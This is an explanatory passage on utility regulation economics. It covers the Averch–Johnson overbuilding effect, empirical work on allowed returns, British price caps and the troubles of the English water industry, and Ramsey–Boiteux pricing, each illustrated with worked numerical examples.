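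Some of the added plant may be worth having, because an unregulated monopolist produces too little. Under the Averch–Johnson effect, the regulated firm uses more capital and less labor than would minimize its costs, whatever amount it produces. According to the lecture notes, its output could be higher or lower than an unregulated monopolist's, since the extra capital raises output while the smaller workforce lowers it.

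### Overbuilding and gold plating

People often call this gold plating, a term that better describes overpaying for equipment or buying equipment that does nothing. The monopolist in the first row of the table could respond to a 10 percent limit by adding $80 million of useless machinery to its $400 million plant. It would keep its old prices and still collect $48 million after wages, which is 10 percent of $480 million. After paying 8 percent for the capital, it would have $9.6 million left. It would have $12 million left with a working plant of $600 million, so in this case it prefers useful capital.

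That makes the problem harder for a commission to spot. An auditor can question an idle machine, but the automatic equipment in the earlier example runs every day and saves wages, so it would pass the "used and useful" test. To object, the commission would have to show in a prudence review that a method with more labor would have cost less, and the company knows far more about both methods than the commission does.

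Averch and Johnson, who applied their model to the American telephone and telegraph industry, found that the same incentive can push a firm into other regulated markets, even at a loss. Suppose the utility invests $100 million in a second market, where it earns only $7 million on capital that costs $8 million to finance. If the commission counts the investment in the rate base, the utility may collect $10 million on it. It can get the missing $3 million by raising prices in its first market, which leaves it $2 million ahead. A rival that operates only in the second market can't recover its losses from customers elsewhere, so it may have to leave even if its costs are lower.

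### A distortion without bad intent

The firm in these examples files honest accounts, charges the prices the commission sets and buys equipment that works. Its managers, who may not know Averch and Johnson's work, recommend a project that earns 10 percent on capital that costs 8 percent over one that earns nothing. The commission wants cheap service, but it allows a return on capital because investors are entitled to one, and it has to base that return on a figure it can check.

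The firm overbuilds because it is maximizing profit under a rule that rewards something slightly different from what the commission wants. This can happen without either side lying or wishing customers harm, so a search for fraud would miss the cause. Replacing the managers with others who also maximize profit wouldn't remove it. More skillful managers could even make the overbuilding worse, because they would favor capital more consistently than managers who chose equipment carelessly.

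The Averch–Johnson effect differs from the slack that sets in when someone else pays a firm's costs. In Cicala's model, managers can bargain harder for cheaper fuel, but they make all the effort and keep only a fraction, 1 − λ, of the savings. If λ is two-thirds, a dollar saved is worth about 33 cents to them. Such a firm pays too much for fuel, whether or not it also owns too much capital. High costs at a regulated firm are therefore not enough to show the Averch–Johnson effect.

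### When the incentive is weak

*A Test of Two Views of the Regulatory Mechanism*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, gives two conditions for the result. The allowed return has to exceed the cost of capital, and the limit has to bind. A 10 percent limit would not affect the choices of a utility that could not earn 10 percent even with the most profitable prices and plant. According to the paper, the model also assumes a regulator who acts on the rate of return.

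Joskow questioned that assumption in 1974. According to Cicala's summary, he argued that commissions use the limit to set prices at formal hearings, but that between hearings a company can earn any return as long as its prices don't rise. This regulatory lag gives the company a reason to choose the cheapest method. Cicala thinks the limit began to matter more in the late 1970s, when many commissions adopted clauses that automatically pass changes in fuel costs on to customers. These clauses tied revenue back to costs without a new hearing.

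How much a delay helps depends on how long the equipment lasts. Suppose the utility chooses the $100 million plant over the $7 million contract three years before its next rate case. Its revenue until then is the same either way, so the plant's extra cost of $1 million a year leaves it $3 million worse off. The commission then adds the plant to the rate base, and the owner earns $2 million a year above its cost of capital, which makes up the loss in eighteen months. Because a plant can last for decades, delay probably does more to discourage waste in running costs than to prevent overbuilding. The utility can also avoid most of the delay by filing a rate case as the plant opens.

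### Do commissions allow more than the cost of capital?

A cautious commission will tend to set a utility's allowed return above what shareholders require, because nobody can observe that requirement exactly and a return that is too low may stop the utility from raising money. The same uncertainty makes the gap between the allowed and required returns hard to measure.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2026), in *Rate of return regulation revisited*, compare the returns that American commissions allowed shareholders with several estimates of what shareholders required. A longer working paper, Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2025), describes the data, which cover about 3,600 electricity and gas rate cases from 1980 to 2022. Their main estimate uses the capital asset pricing model, a standard formula in finance:

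cost of equity = risk-free rate + β × market risk premium

The risk-free rate is the yield on safe government bonds. The market risk premium is the extra return that investors expect from shares in general, and β (beta) measures how strongly a company's shares move with the market. If government bonds yield 4 percent, β is 0.6 and the premium is 5 percent, shareholders require 7 percent. If a commission allowed them 10 percent, the gap between the allowed and required returns would be 3 percentage points.

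Their central estimate of the gap is generally between 2 and 5 points. Assumptions more favorable to the companies reduce it to between 0.5 and 2, but those assumptions also imply that utilities in the 1980s and 1990s earned far less than their shareholders required. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find this implausible because the companies kept investing heavily. British regulators allowed returns up to 4 points lower than American regulators did, and British utilities still attracted investment, although conditions in the two countries differ. Utilities typically raise about half their capital from shareholders, so a gap of 4 points on equity is a gap of about 2 points on total capital, like the one between 10 and 8 percent in the examples above.

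Rode and Fischbeck (2019) had already noticed that allowed returns had not followed interest rates down. They checked whether utilities had taken on more debt or become riskier, and whether investors had begun to demand higher returns for holding shares in general. According to the summary in an early draft by Dunkle Werner and Jarvis (2022), each had mostly moved in the wrong direction to explain the gap. Rode and Fischbeck did find that commissions seemed reluctant to set the return on equity below 10 percent, regardless of interest rates.

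The companies' control over the timing of rate cases may be part of the explanation. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis find that allowed returns rise faster after an increase in government bond yields than they fall after a decrease, though they eventually reflect about half of either change. Each additional year between rate cases is also associated with a gap about 0.14 points wider. One would expect this if utilities file quickly when their allowed return looks low and wait when it looks generous. Commissions also round the return to whole numbers surprisingly often, although a fraction of a point can be worth millions of dollars.

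### Do utilities build too much?

Early studies of American electricity generation by Courville (1974), Spann (1974) and Petersen (1975) all reported evidence for the effect. Dunkle Werner and Jarvis, citing surveys by Joskow and Nancy Rose (1989) and by Joskow alone (2005), note that economists have since regarded the evidence as quite weak. They point out that many studies compared different companies at a single time, so differences in the companies' circumstances could look like effects of regulation. They add that other studies had small samples or used data on individual plants, although the return is earned by the company as a whole.

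A more indirect sign, mentioned in the lecture notes, is that American utilities made little use of peak-load pricing. A utility needs enough plant to meet demand at the busiest hour. If it charged more at that hour, some customers would shift their use to other times, and it would need less plant. A company that profits from owning plant has little reason to encourage that shift. The observation fits the theory, but utilities may have had other reasons to keep their prices simple.

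Cicala had a better opportunity to see what regulation does. From the late 1990s, some American states made utilities sell their power plants or transfer them to unregulated affiliates, and the plants then had to compete in wholesale markets. Other states dropped similar plans after California's electricity crisis of 2000–2001. Cicala used data from 1990 to 2009 to compare coal plants that left regulation with plants whose regulation had not changed. The plants compared were within 200 miles of each other and had burned the same type of coal.

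Cicala's most direct evidence on Averch and Johnson's theory comes from how plants met limits on sulfur pollution. A plant could switch to low-sulfur coal or install a scrubber, which removes sulfur from the exhaust. Scrubbers cost around $400 per kilowatt of capacity, compared with $1,000 to $1,500 for an entire coal plant. Regulated plants were more likely to install scrubbers, while deregulated plants were more likely to switch coal. This fits the theory, because scrubbers require more capital. There may be another explanation, though, because a scrubber lets a plant keep burning high-sulfur coal from local mines, and Cicala also found signs that regulation protected local mines from competition.

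Cicala's best-known result is that deregulated plants paid 12 percent less for coal. He attributes this mainly to hidden information. Gas has a public market price that a commission can check, and deregulation did not change what plants paid for it. Plants buy coal under confidential contracts, so a commission can't easily tell whether a company got a good price. Han, Houde and colleagues (2021) reanalyzed the coal prices with methods that give less weight to extreme cases and found a fall of 3 to 5 percent, which was not statistically significant. Most of the difference between the two estimates came from seven plants owned by one Illinois company, Commonwealth Edison, which had renegotiated an unusually expensive contract in 1992, years before its state discussed deregulation. Cicala (2021) replied that these plants had unusual costs but responded to deregulation as other overpaying plants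 did, by cutting the prices they paid. Han and colleagues did not examine the scrubbers, so the dispute does not affect that result.

Dunkle Werner and Jarvis test whether the same utility owns more capital when its allowed return is higher. They compare changes from one rate case to the next and adjust for conditions that affected all utilities at the time. In the 2026 version, an additional percentage point of return on equity is associated with 2 to 4 percent more capital. The 2025 version finds the clearest increase in local distribution networks and no significant increase in operating expenses overall. A utility that was merely growing or careless would probably have spent more on both capital and operations.

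This still doesn't prove that higher returns cause utilities to overbuild. A commission that wants more construction may allow a higher return to fund it, in which case the investment plan causes the return. Some utilities may also have bought existing equipment from affiliates or other companies, which enlarges the rate base without adding equipment to the system. And extra investment is not always excessive, because other obstacles, such as the difficulty of getting permits, may lead utilities to build too little.

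The finding also fits poorly with the model that inspired it. In the table above, the firm builds less as the allowed return rises, whereas actual utilities seem to build more. One possible reason is that the firm in the model expands until its customers will pay no more. A real utility needs a commission's approval to invest, and its customers need electricity even at a higher price. A wider gap therefore gives the utility more reason to fight for each approval. The simple example of the plant and the contract may describe this better than the full model does.

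The cost of overbuilding appears modest next to the cost of the generous return. In the 2025 working paper, customers overpaid by an average of $6.2 billion a year for the capital utilities already had. Including the effect on investment raises the figure to $7.2 billion, with estimates from $3.1 to $10.6 billion depending on the method used to calculate the cost of equity. For comparison, investor-owned utilities sold $204 billion of electricity in 2019. Most of the $7.2 billion is a transfer from customers to shareholders rather than a waste of resources. In the 2022 draft, an extra percentage point of return raised new investment by about 5 percent, and customers might have been overpaying by $2 to $20 billion a year. However, that draft's preferred method relied on the timing of rate cases, and the later versions use a different one.

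Dunkle Werner and Jarvis suggest that commissions hold rate cases on a fixed schedule, hire more financial experts, and estimate the cost of equity themselves before the company proposes a figure. They also consider a formula that would adjust the return automatically when interest rates change, though California's regulators were disappointed with theirs. These measures could save customers most of the excess cost, since most of it comes from the return itself. But the company would still earn its profit on capital, and would still prefer the $100 million plant to the $7 million contract whenever the commission allowed a return even slightly higher than investors require. A regulator has to stop basing profit on the rate base to remove that preference, which is the aim of price caps.

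## Does capping prices instead of profits work better?

Under a price cap, the regulator limits what a firm may charge for several years and lets it keep whatever it saves in that time. The firm's profit no longer depends on how much capital it owns, so while the cap lasts, it has no reason to build an expensive plant when a contract would cost less. Britain adopted price caps for the monopolies it privatized, starting with British Telecom (BT) in 1984. Caps have reduced costs in some industries, but regulators found them harder to set than their inventor expected. In the English water industry, they did not prevent heavy debts or sewage pollution.

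### A cap for British Telecom

When the government decided in 1982 to sell BT, the Department of Industry wanted to set maximum and minimum rates of return and reassess them every five years. Alan Walters, the prime minister's economic adviser, objected that this kind of regulation had caused problems in the United States and proposed a levy on BT's profits that would fall as its output rose. The department asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to judge between the two plans.

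Littlechild's first draft recommended neither. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside* (2024), he recalls then borrowing an idea from the "Buzby Bond", an earlier plan to raise private money for BT while the state still owned it. The plan would have required BT to keep price increases at least two percentage points below inflation. BT's own advisers had suggested the link to inflation, so he thought BT would find it hard to object. His *Regulation of British Telecommunications' Profitability* (1983) proposed a cap of this kind on line rentals and local calls, where BT was unlikely to face competition soon.

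Littlechild wanted to avoid the weak incentives of American regulatory practice, its calculations of a fair profit and its drawn-out legal proceedings. *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?* (Green, 1997) reports that he also thought a fixed formula would reduce the risk of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates, because the formula left the regulator little discretion.

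Littlechild saw the cap as a stopgap until competition arrived, and Hansard (1983), the record of debates in Parliament, shows that the government accepted it on those terms. In the same debate, the MP Tim Eggar asked whether BT might already be earning too much and whether new technology might reduce its costs. If so, he said, the regulator ought to be able to look at those costs. A cap that starts too high or falls too slowly can leave customers paying monopoly prices for years.

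Littlechild expected the government and BT to agree on the rate of decrease within a few weeks, but they took about fifteen months. The Treasury wanted prices to fall by 3 to 5 percent a year relative to inflation, and perhaps by 7.5 percent, while BT offered at most 1 percent. They settled on 3 percent after extending the cap to long-distance calls.

### How the formula works

The usual formula for a price cap is:

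Allowed price rise = RPI − X + Y

RPI is the annual rise in the Retail Price Index, a British measure of inflation. X is the yearly cut in prices, relative to inflation, that the regulator requires. Y covers costs that the firm may pass on to customers. If inflation is 5 percent, X is 3 percent and Y is zero, prices may rise by 2 percent. For a firm with several services, the limit can apply to a weighted average of its prices, which lets the firm raise one price if it lowers another.

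British Gas could pass on the cost of the gas it bought, which made up nearly half its costs and depended on a wholesale market it did not control. When gas became cheaper after privatization, customers benefited immediately. But a firm gains nothing by cutting a cost it can pass on in full, so the pass-through term Y should include only costs the firm can do little about.

To choose X, the regulator forecasts what an efficient firm would need to spend. It asks the company for a business plan, checks the proposed investment, and compares the company's running costs with those of similar companies. It then looks for a starting price and a value of X that satisfy this equation over the life of the cap:

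Present value of revenue = present value of (running costs + depreciation + return on assets)

An American commission adds up largely the same costs in a rate case, but it starts from what the company spent in a past year, while the British regulator estimates what an efficient company could achieve in the future. The price then follows the formula for about five years, even if the company does better or worse than the forecast. In the system Green describes, a company that rejected the regulator's proposal could take its case to the Monopolies and Mergers Commission, the competition tribunal.

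### What a firm keeps over five years

Suppose a firm charges £100 for a year's service, which exactly covers its costs, including the return its investors require. Inflation is 3 percent and X is 2 percent, so the price may rise by 1 percent a year. The firm's costs would also rise by 1 percent a year if it did only what the regulator expected. The table shows how much the firm earns above its costs if it cuts them by a further 10 percent, in either year one or year four.

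| Year | Capped price | Cost after the saving | Kept if it saves from year one | Kept if it saves from year four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100.00 | £90.00 | £10.00 | £0 |
| 2 | £101.00 | £90.90 | £10.10 | £0 |
| 3 | £102.01 | £91.81 | £10.20 | £0 |
| 4 | £103.03 | £92.73 | £10.30 | £10.30 |
| 5 | £104.06 | £93.65 | £10.41 | £10.41 |
| Total | | | £51.01 | £20.71 |

The early saver keeps about two and a half times as much as the late one. If the regulator sets the year-six price equal to the cost it observes, both firms must charge £94.59 instead of the £105.10 the old formula would have allowed, and customers receive the whole saving from then on.

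A firm that discovers the saving in year five has a reason to wait. If it acts at once, it keeps £10.41 before the regulator takes the saving away at the review. If it waits until year six, the regulator sees only the old, higher costs and leaves the price at £105.10, and the firm can keep £53.61 over the next five years. Holding back because good performance brings a stricter target is called the ratchet effect.

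The regulator could review the cap more often to pass savings on to customers sooner, but that would also shrink the firm's reward for cutting costs. With a review every year, the firm in the example would keep only about £10 no matter when it made the saving, and the cap would be close to the cost-based regulation it was meant to replace.

A regulator can also lower the price gradually after the review. BT's regulator did this in 1988, when it raised X from 3 to 4.5 so that the company's excess return would disappear by the end of the next period. In the example, the regulator could raise X from 2 to about 4.1, so that the price fell to the level of cost in year ten. Customers would then wait longer for the full benefit, and the firm would keep about another £21.

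### The return of profit regulation

Littlechild faced this choice himself after he became Britain's electricity regulator. The caps that the government set in 1990 let twelve regional distribution companies raise their prices an average of 1.3 percent a year faster than inflation. Their profits soon exceeded forecasts, and politicians and newspapers urged him to intervene. He refused to change the caps before they expired in 1995 because he thought breaking the government's first promise to investors would undermine the whole approach.

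At the review, the companies' cost forecasts implied no price cut beyond inflation. Littlechild responded with the lowest costs he could imagine, which implied an immediate average cut of 31 percent, followed by an X of 3. He knew he could not justify all these numbers, but he wanted to make the companies argue against them. The result was an immediate cut of 11 to 17 percent, followed by an X of 2.

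The outcome also depended on how Littlechild valued the companies' assets, much as it had in American disputes over "fair value". His office considered three methods and calculated that they would allow the companies between £0.5 billion and £2.75 billion in present value. The companies wanted values based on current costs. Littlechild started from what investors had paid for the shares, which was about 60 percent of the current-cost value, and then raised that figure by about half.

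Before the new caps took effect, one of the companies, Northern Electric, tried to fend off a takeover by offering its shareholders a payment worth twice what they had paid for the company four years earlier. After a public outcry, Littlechild reopened the review in March 1995. The companies' cost figures gave him no reason to change his proposals, but he felt he had to respond. He ordered further cuts of about 10 percent, which he justified largely by changing the asset values. In hindsight, he thought he had been trying to run a price cap while the media demanded rate-of-return regulation.

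Joskow (2008), in *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks*, explains why regulators have trouble keeping price caps separate from profit regulation. Regulators can use statistical comparisons to estimate how much a company should spend on running costs, but these comparisons work poorly for capital because companies have equipment of different ages and serve different areas. Regulators therefore went back to rate bases, depreciation schedules and allowed returns for capital. New plant still enters the asset base at the next review, so the Averch–Johnson effect can return.

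The method also became more complicated. Littlechild planned ten months for his proposals and another six for any appeal. In January 2021, the water companies' prices for 2020 to 2025 were still not final, even though discussions about the next period had already begun.

A cap can still give a company more reason to cut costs than ordinary rate-of-return regulation does, because the company knows roughly when the next review will come and the regulator can exclude costs that an efficient company would avoid. Joskow calls price caps a form of institutionalized regulatory lag, meaning a built-in delay before prices are reset.

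### Did costs fall?

BT's prices are a poor test of the cap, because the formula required them to fall relative to inflation. Judging the incentive requires knowing whether BT's costs fell faster than they would have under other rules. Its profits were high by the end of the first period, but that could mean that BT had worked harder to save money or that the government had set X too low. BT also began to face competition during this time. Long-distance charges had fallen in 1981 and 1982, before the cap, and the minister responsible attributed this to competition.

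The British electricity companies remained local monopolies, so their record is easier to interpret. Joskow cites Domah and Pollitt (2001) as the most comprehensive study of what happened after privatization. The study compared the regional companies' performance between 1990 and 2000 with several benchmarks and found significantly higher productivity and lower controllable costs. But costs and prices rose at first and fell sharply only after 1995. The timing suggests that the first, generous caps did little for customers, though the companies may also have needed time to reorganize.

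The clearest change was in the cost of balancing supply and demand on the national grid. From 1990, the company responsible could pass this cost on to customers, and the cost rose from about $75 million a year to almost $400 million in 1993/94. In 1994, the regulator introduced a scheme that gave the company a share of any savings and made it pay a share of any overruns. By 1999/2000, the annual cost had fallen to about $25 million. Such a large fall is hard to explain without the new incentive, even though there was no similar company under the old rules to compare it with.

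Customers also had fewer power cuts and spent less time without electricity. Studies in Argentina, Chile, New Zealand and elsewhere found gains in productivity and service quality. But many of the networks in these studies had performed very badly before the rules changed, and governments often privatized and reorganized them at the same time. Joskow finds the results encouraging but says it is difficult to separate the effect of the caps from that of the other changes.

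### What the cap left out in water

In 1983, Littlechild and his colleague Michael Beesley wrote that a price cap was unsuitable where competition was not expected to emerge. Competition was not expected among water companies, but in 1986 Littlechild recommended a cap for them too, because he thought it would be simpler and cheaper than regulating profits. He hoped that comparisons between companies could take the place of direct competition.

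The government sold the ten regional water authorities of England and Wales in 1989. They had a large backlog of investment, so their price cap was RPI + K, with K between 3 and 7 percent a year for the first five years. As Green explains, K combined the usual deduction for efficiency with an addition for the cost of meeting quality targets. The companies could reduce their costs by more than the first caps allowed for, and many earned high profits.

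Under a price cap, a firm can profit from harmful savings as well as good ones. In the five-year example, the firm keeps £10 in the first year whether it organizes its work better or stops maintaining its sewers. If the neglected sewers fail after the next review, the firm has already kept the money. Some of the harm falls on people who swim or fish in the rivers and have no say in the firm's decisions.

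Nor does the price formula limit how much a company may borrow. Suppose a company has £1,000 million of assets, and the regulator allows a return of 6 percent. This assumes that half the money comes from lenders at 4 percent and half from shareholders who require 8 percent. If the company instead borrows four-fifths of the money at the same interest rate, its shareholders do much better in a normal year:

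| | Half borrowed | Four-fifths borrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed return | £60m | £60m |
| Interest | £20m | £32m |
| Left for shareholders | £40m | £28m |
| Shareholders' capital | £500m | £200m |
| Shareholders' return | 8% | 14% |
| Left after a £30m cost overrun | £10m | −£2m |

Lenders may charge more as the debt grows, which reduces the gain. But unless the regulator adjusts prices or limits borrowing, the owners have a reason to take on debt, and customers may be left with a company that cannot absorb the losses from a bad year.

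Thames Water has about 16 million customers and about £20 billion of debt. Its investors called it "uninvestible" in March 2024 and refused to put in more money, according to Sandle's *Britain's Thames Water says creditors back $3.8 billion funding lifeline*. Reuters' *Thames Water creditors propose 'golden share' to avoid nationalization* (2026) reports that successive owners had failed to invest enough in its aging infrastructure. The company has relied on emergency loans, and its sewage discharges have angered the public.

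The problems go beyond one company. *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee, describes overuse of storm overflows, frequent pollution incidents and too many interruptions to supply. The committee found that drinking water worked relatively well. The same companies provide drinking water and sewage services, so the cap alone can't explain the sewage failures. The committee wants regulators to inspect more, verify the companies' data and track the combined effect of minor pollution incidents.

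### The inquiry and the reform

The government set up the Independent Water Commission under Jon Cunliffe in October 2024, and its *Final Report* (2025) made 88 recommendations. *Independent Water Commission Report could lead to dramatic improvements for environment*, a Rivers Trust statement (Woodard, 2025), lists the failings the commission identified, including short-term planning, weak and conflicting regulations, poor direction from government, and too much attention to keeping bills low. A regulator that keeps prices down by postponing necessary work only delays the cost to customers.

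CMS's *A change in course for the water industry* adds that the proposed reforms would make companies map their pipes and treatment works and assess their condition. On the day the report appeared, the government confirmed that it would replace Ofwat, the industry's economic regulator, with a single new regulator. Ofwat (2025) replied that it had been working hard to fix the industry's problems, but accepted that the findings on economic regulation were important and promised to help set up its successor. It had already completed a price review that, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, provided £104 billion for the next five years.

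The companies' trade association, Water UK, wants the government to proceed with Cunliffe's reforms before deciding who should own the industry. As UA.News' *Details of England's water sector reform expected in 2027* reports, the association says uncertainty is damaging investors' confidence. It warns that a credit downgrade across the sector could add £40 a year to every customer's bill.

The government published a white paper in January 2026 and later decided to go further. In September, Defra, the environment department, announced in *Pathway to stronger public control of the water industry revealed* that a new Water Bill would remove limits that prevent the state from owning more than a few percent of the large English water companies. The government still expects to rely on private investment. In November, Hardy (2026) told Parliament in *Regional water councils* that local leaders would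 set up eight councils to help shape investment plans. As of December 2, the bill had not appeared, according to the Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*, and Ofwat was still operating.

Ofwat's decisions include what to do about Thames Water. LBC's *Thames Water creditors submit final £10bn rescue plan to get Government backing* reports that the company's creditors have offered to put in £3.5 billion of new capital, lend more than £6.5 billion and write off £6.4 billion of its debt to them. They would also set aside £1.47 billion to fix the company's problems if the regulator temporarily waived some performance penalties. The board supports the plan as the fastest route to recovery. In September, the parliamentary committee had opposed the creditors' takeover, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has said nationalization would be the best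 solution.

### Repairing the cap

Regulators can discourage neglect by penalizing poor service. Britain's electricity regulator sets each distribution company targets for the number of power cuts and the time customers spend without power. The company earns more if it beats the targets and less if it misses them. Joskow thinks these incentives probably explain why service didn't deteriorate when companies cut costs.

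A penalty works only if it reflects both the harm and the chance of detection. Suppose a water company saves £10 million by neglecting its sewers, and the resulting spills do £15 million of damage. A £5 million fine leaves the company £5 million ahead, while a £15 million fine makes the neglect unprofitable. If the regulator detects the neglect only half the time, the fine has to be £30 million to have the same expected effect.

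A company already short of money may not be able to both pay such a fine and repair its sewers. The parliamentary committee would therefore rather move failing companies into turnaround programs quickly than keep increasing fines. It thinks companies that refuse to change should face special administration, a temporary form of public control that can end with new owners.

Profit sharing deals with a different weakness, which is that the regulator can't predict how far costs will fall. The cap stays in place for several years, but the company has to return part of any profit above a certain level to customers. If the firm in the five-year example had to return half of its extra profit, it would keep £25.50 from the early saving instead of £51.01. Customers would benefit sooner, but the firm would have less reason to look for savings. Green adds that the regulator would need audited costs every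 year, a heavy burden for both sides. In 2004, the electricity regulator tried a more elaborate version for investment, a menu of contracts that let each company choose how much of any saving it would keep.

A third fix is to set a single allowance for capital and running costs. Suppose a water company can stop a sewer from overflowing by building a £10 million tank, or by paying landowners £9 million over five years to keep rainwater out of the drains. With separate allowances, only the tank adds to the company's asset base, so the company may prefer it if the allowed return is generous.

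With a single allowance, the regulator could give the company £10 million for the job, whichever method it chose. It could then add a fixed share of what the company spent, say 60 percent, to the asset base and let customers pay for the rest right away. The tank would add £6 million to the asset base and the payments £5.4 million, so the difference would shrink from £10 million to £0.6 million. The company could also keep part of the £1 million it would save by choosing the cheaper method.

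A single allowance makes a company's split between capital and running costs less important, but the regulator still has to decide how large the allowance should be, and for that it needs to know how much the company ought to spend in total. Joskow notes that the United States used a combined measure of productivity in its first price caps for telephone companies. Electricity regulators rejected that approach because electricity networks contained equipment of such different ages, some of it decades old, that they could not make accurate comparisons.

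## How should a monopolist's fixed costs be divided among its customers?

A revenue requirement or price cap limits what a utility collects overall, but someone still has to decide how much each customer pays. The cost of the shared network is the hardest to divide, because prices equal to marginal cost would not cover it.

Netz describes a family of simple accounting methods, called fully distributed cost, that divide a shared cost in proportion to each service's revenue, output or directly attributable costs. The choice among them is arbitrary but makes a large difference. If a service accounts for 60 percent of a company's units but only 30 percent of its revenue, it bears $60 of a $100 shared cost when the split is based on output and $30 when it is based on revenue. None of the methods takes into account how customers will react to the resulting price.

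Some costs that look shared are caused by particular customers. Peak-load pricing, for example, charges the cost of a power company's generating capacity to customers who use power at the busiest hour, because their demand determines how much capacity the company needs. If fuel costs $1 per unit and capacity $3, the efficient price in the simplest case is $4 at the busiest hour and $1 at other times. These prices cover all the costs as long as doubling capacity doubles its cost. It is harder to divide a cost that no group of customers causes by itself, such as the fixed cost of a natural monopoly.

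### Ramsey's tax problem

The standard answer began as a theory of taxation. The economist A. C. Pigou asked the mathematician Frank Ramsey how a government should tax different goods to raise a given sum with the least harm. Ramsey (1927), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, found that taxes should reduce the consumption of every good by the same proportion, at least when the sum is small. Goods that people cut back on very little when the price rises therefore need a higher tax.

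Marcel Boiteux, an economist at the French state electricity company, Électricité de France (EDF), solved the same problem for a public monopoly in 1956. He replaced the government's revenue target with the company's need to break even. Stiglitz, in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation*, thinks Boiteux found the result independently, whereas Rochet, in *Obituary, Marcel Boiteux*, describes him as applying Ramsey's rule. Boiteux used the result to redesign EDF's prices. William Baumol and David Bradford introduced the idea to many English-speaking economists in a 1970 article, which Truth on the Market's *'Optimal Departures from Marginal Cost Pricing'* calls a cornerstone of the economics of utility regulation.

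Economists call the resulting prices Ramsey prices, or Ramsey–Boiteux prices. If the price one group pays does not affect how much another group buys, each group's price satisfies:

(p − c)/p = k/ε

Here p is the group's price and c is the marginal cost of serving it, so the left side is the share of the price that goes toward the fixed cost. The elasticity of demand, ε (epsilon), is the percentage by which the group's purchases fall when its price rises by 1 percent. The number k is the same for every group. The regulator raises k from zero, where every price equals marginal cost, until the firm breaks even.

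### Two groups and one network

Suppose a network has a fixed cost of $100 and a marginal cost of $2 per unit. The first group of customers has few alternatives and an elasticity of 0.5. The second can switch easily and has an elasticity of 2. Neither elasticity changes with price. The firm breaks even when k is 0.25. For the first group, the formula gives (p − 2)/p = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so the price is $4.00. For the second, it gives (p − 2)/p = 0.25/2 = 0.125, so the price is about $2.29. The table compares these prices with the single price that would also cover the firm's costs.

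| | First group | Second group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform price | $3.28 | $3.28 | |
| Units sold | 44 | 34 | 78 |
| Paid toward the fixed cost | $56.50 | $43.50 | $100 |
| Ramsey price | $4.00 | $2.29 | |
| Units sold | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Paid toward the fixed cost | $80 | $20 | $100 |
| Change in buyers' gain | −$30 | +$48 | +$18 |

Moving from the uniform price to Ramsey prices reduces the first group's consumer surplus (the buyers' gain in the table) by about $30 and raises the second group's by about $48. At a price of $2, the first group would buy 57 units and the second 91. The uniform price reduces those purchases by 22 percent for the first group and 63 percent for the second. Ramsey prices reduce them by 29 and 23 percent, which is much closer to the equal proportions that Ramsey recommended.

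The improvement comes from collecting more of the fixed cost from the group that loses less per dollar collected. When a price rises, buyers pay the firm more for each unit they still purchase, but the firm loses its margin on the units they no longer purchase. At the uniform price, collecting one more dollar toward the fixed cost would cost the first group $1.24 if it came from them, and the second group about $4.55 if it came from them, because so many of the second group's members would stop buying. At the Ramsey prices, another dollar costs either group about $1.33, so shifting the burden no longer helps.

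The formula needs adjusting when the price of one service affects demand for another. If customers who give up one service switch to another from the same firm, a price increase drives away less business than the ordinary elasticity implies. Joskow explains that the Ramsey prices of such substitutes should be higher. Charging different prices for the same product works only if customers can't resell it. Otherwise, the second group in the example could buy units for $2.29 and sell them to the first for less than $4.

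### Charging the customers who can't leave

In the example, the first group buys 40 of the 110 units but pays 80 percent of the fixed cost because it has no alternative. Stiglitz finds "something distinctly unpleasant" in Ramsey's recommendation, since it implies high taxes on necessities, which poor people can't easily do without. Netz describes a study by Ann Friedlaender (1992) that found a similar problem in American rail freight. Competition held some of the railroads' prices down to marginal cost, so coal shippers with no other way to move their coal would have had to cover the fixed costs alone. Friedlaender thought this would raise their rates to "socially unacceptable levels".

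An unregulated monopolist that could charge each group separately would also set higher prices for captive customers. As Joskow points out, Ramsey prices have the same structure as the monopolist's and differ only in their level, because a regulator limits them to what the firm needs to break even. A customer therefore can't tell whether a firm is charging Ramsey prices or monopoly prices just from seeing that captive buyers pay more.

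Perhaps for this reason, regulators seldom follow the rule closely. Netz knew of no empirical study that had found regulated prices matching it. One study in her survey concluded that, to comply, Japanese electric utilities might have to raise household rates a great deal but lower industrial rates only slightly.

One reply is to give more weight to losses that fall on people with less money. Ramsey assumed everybody was identical, so he did not have to consider who paid. Diamond and Mirrlees later studied redistribution and revenue together in *Optimal Taxation*. In the pricing formula, the regulator would use a smaller k for groups whose losses it counts more heavily. In the example, the move to Ramsey prices remains worthwhile unless a dollar to the first group counts for more than about 1.6 times as much as a dollar to the second. The uniform price would be best only if a dollar to the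 first group counted for about 3.7 times as much. Between those two ratios, some price difference smaller than Ramsey's is better than either.

The weights should depend on people's circumstances, not their elasticities, because a captive customer may be a profitable coal shipper or a poor household. Stiglitz adds that governments can redistribute through income taxes, which reduces the need to do it through prices. But a utility commission cannot set income taxes, so it may still want to protect poor customers through their bills.

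### A fixed charge instead of a higher price

Stiglitz also points out that if everybody were identical, the government could charge each person the same lump sum and would not need to tax goods. A two-part tariff applies this idea to a utility. If the network in the example has 50 customers, each can pay a fixed charge of $2 plus $2 per unit. The fixed charges cover the $100, and customers buy 148 units, the efficient number. Customers with fewer alternatives pay the same rates as everyone else.

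This works only if everyone stays connected. A customer who gains $1.50 from the service at $2 per unit will refuse to pay a $2 fixed charge, even though he would have paid up to $1.50 toward the network. A company can keep more small users by offering two plans, one with a $1 fixed charge and a price of $2.50 per unit, and another with a $3 fixed charge and a price of $2 per unit. Anyone who uses more than four units saves money with the second plan, so heavy users choose it without the company having to know who they are. But small users buy less at $2.50 than they would at $2.

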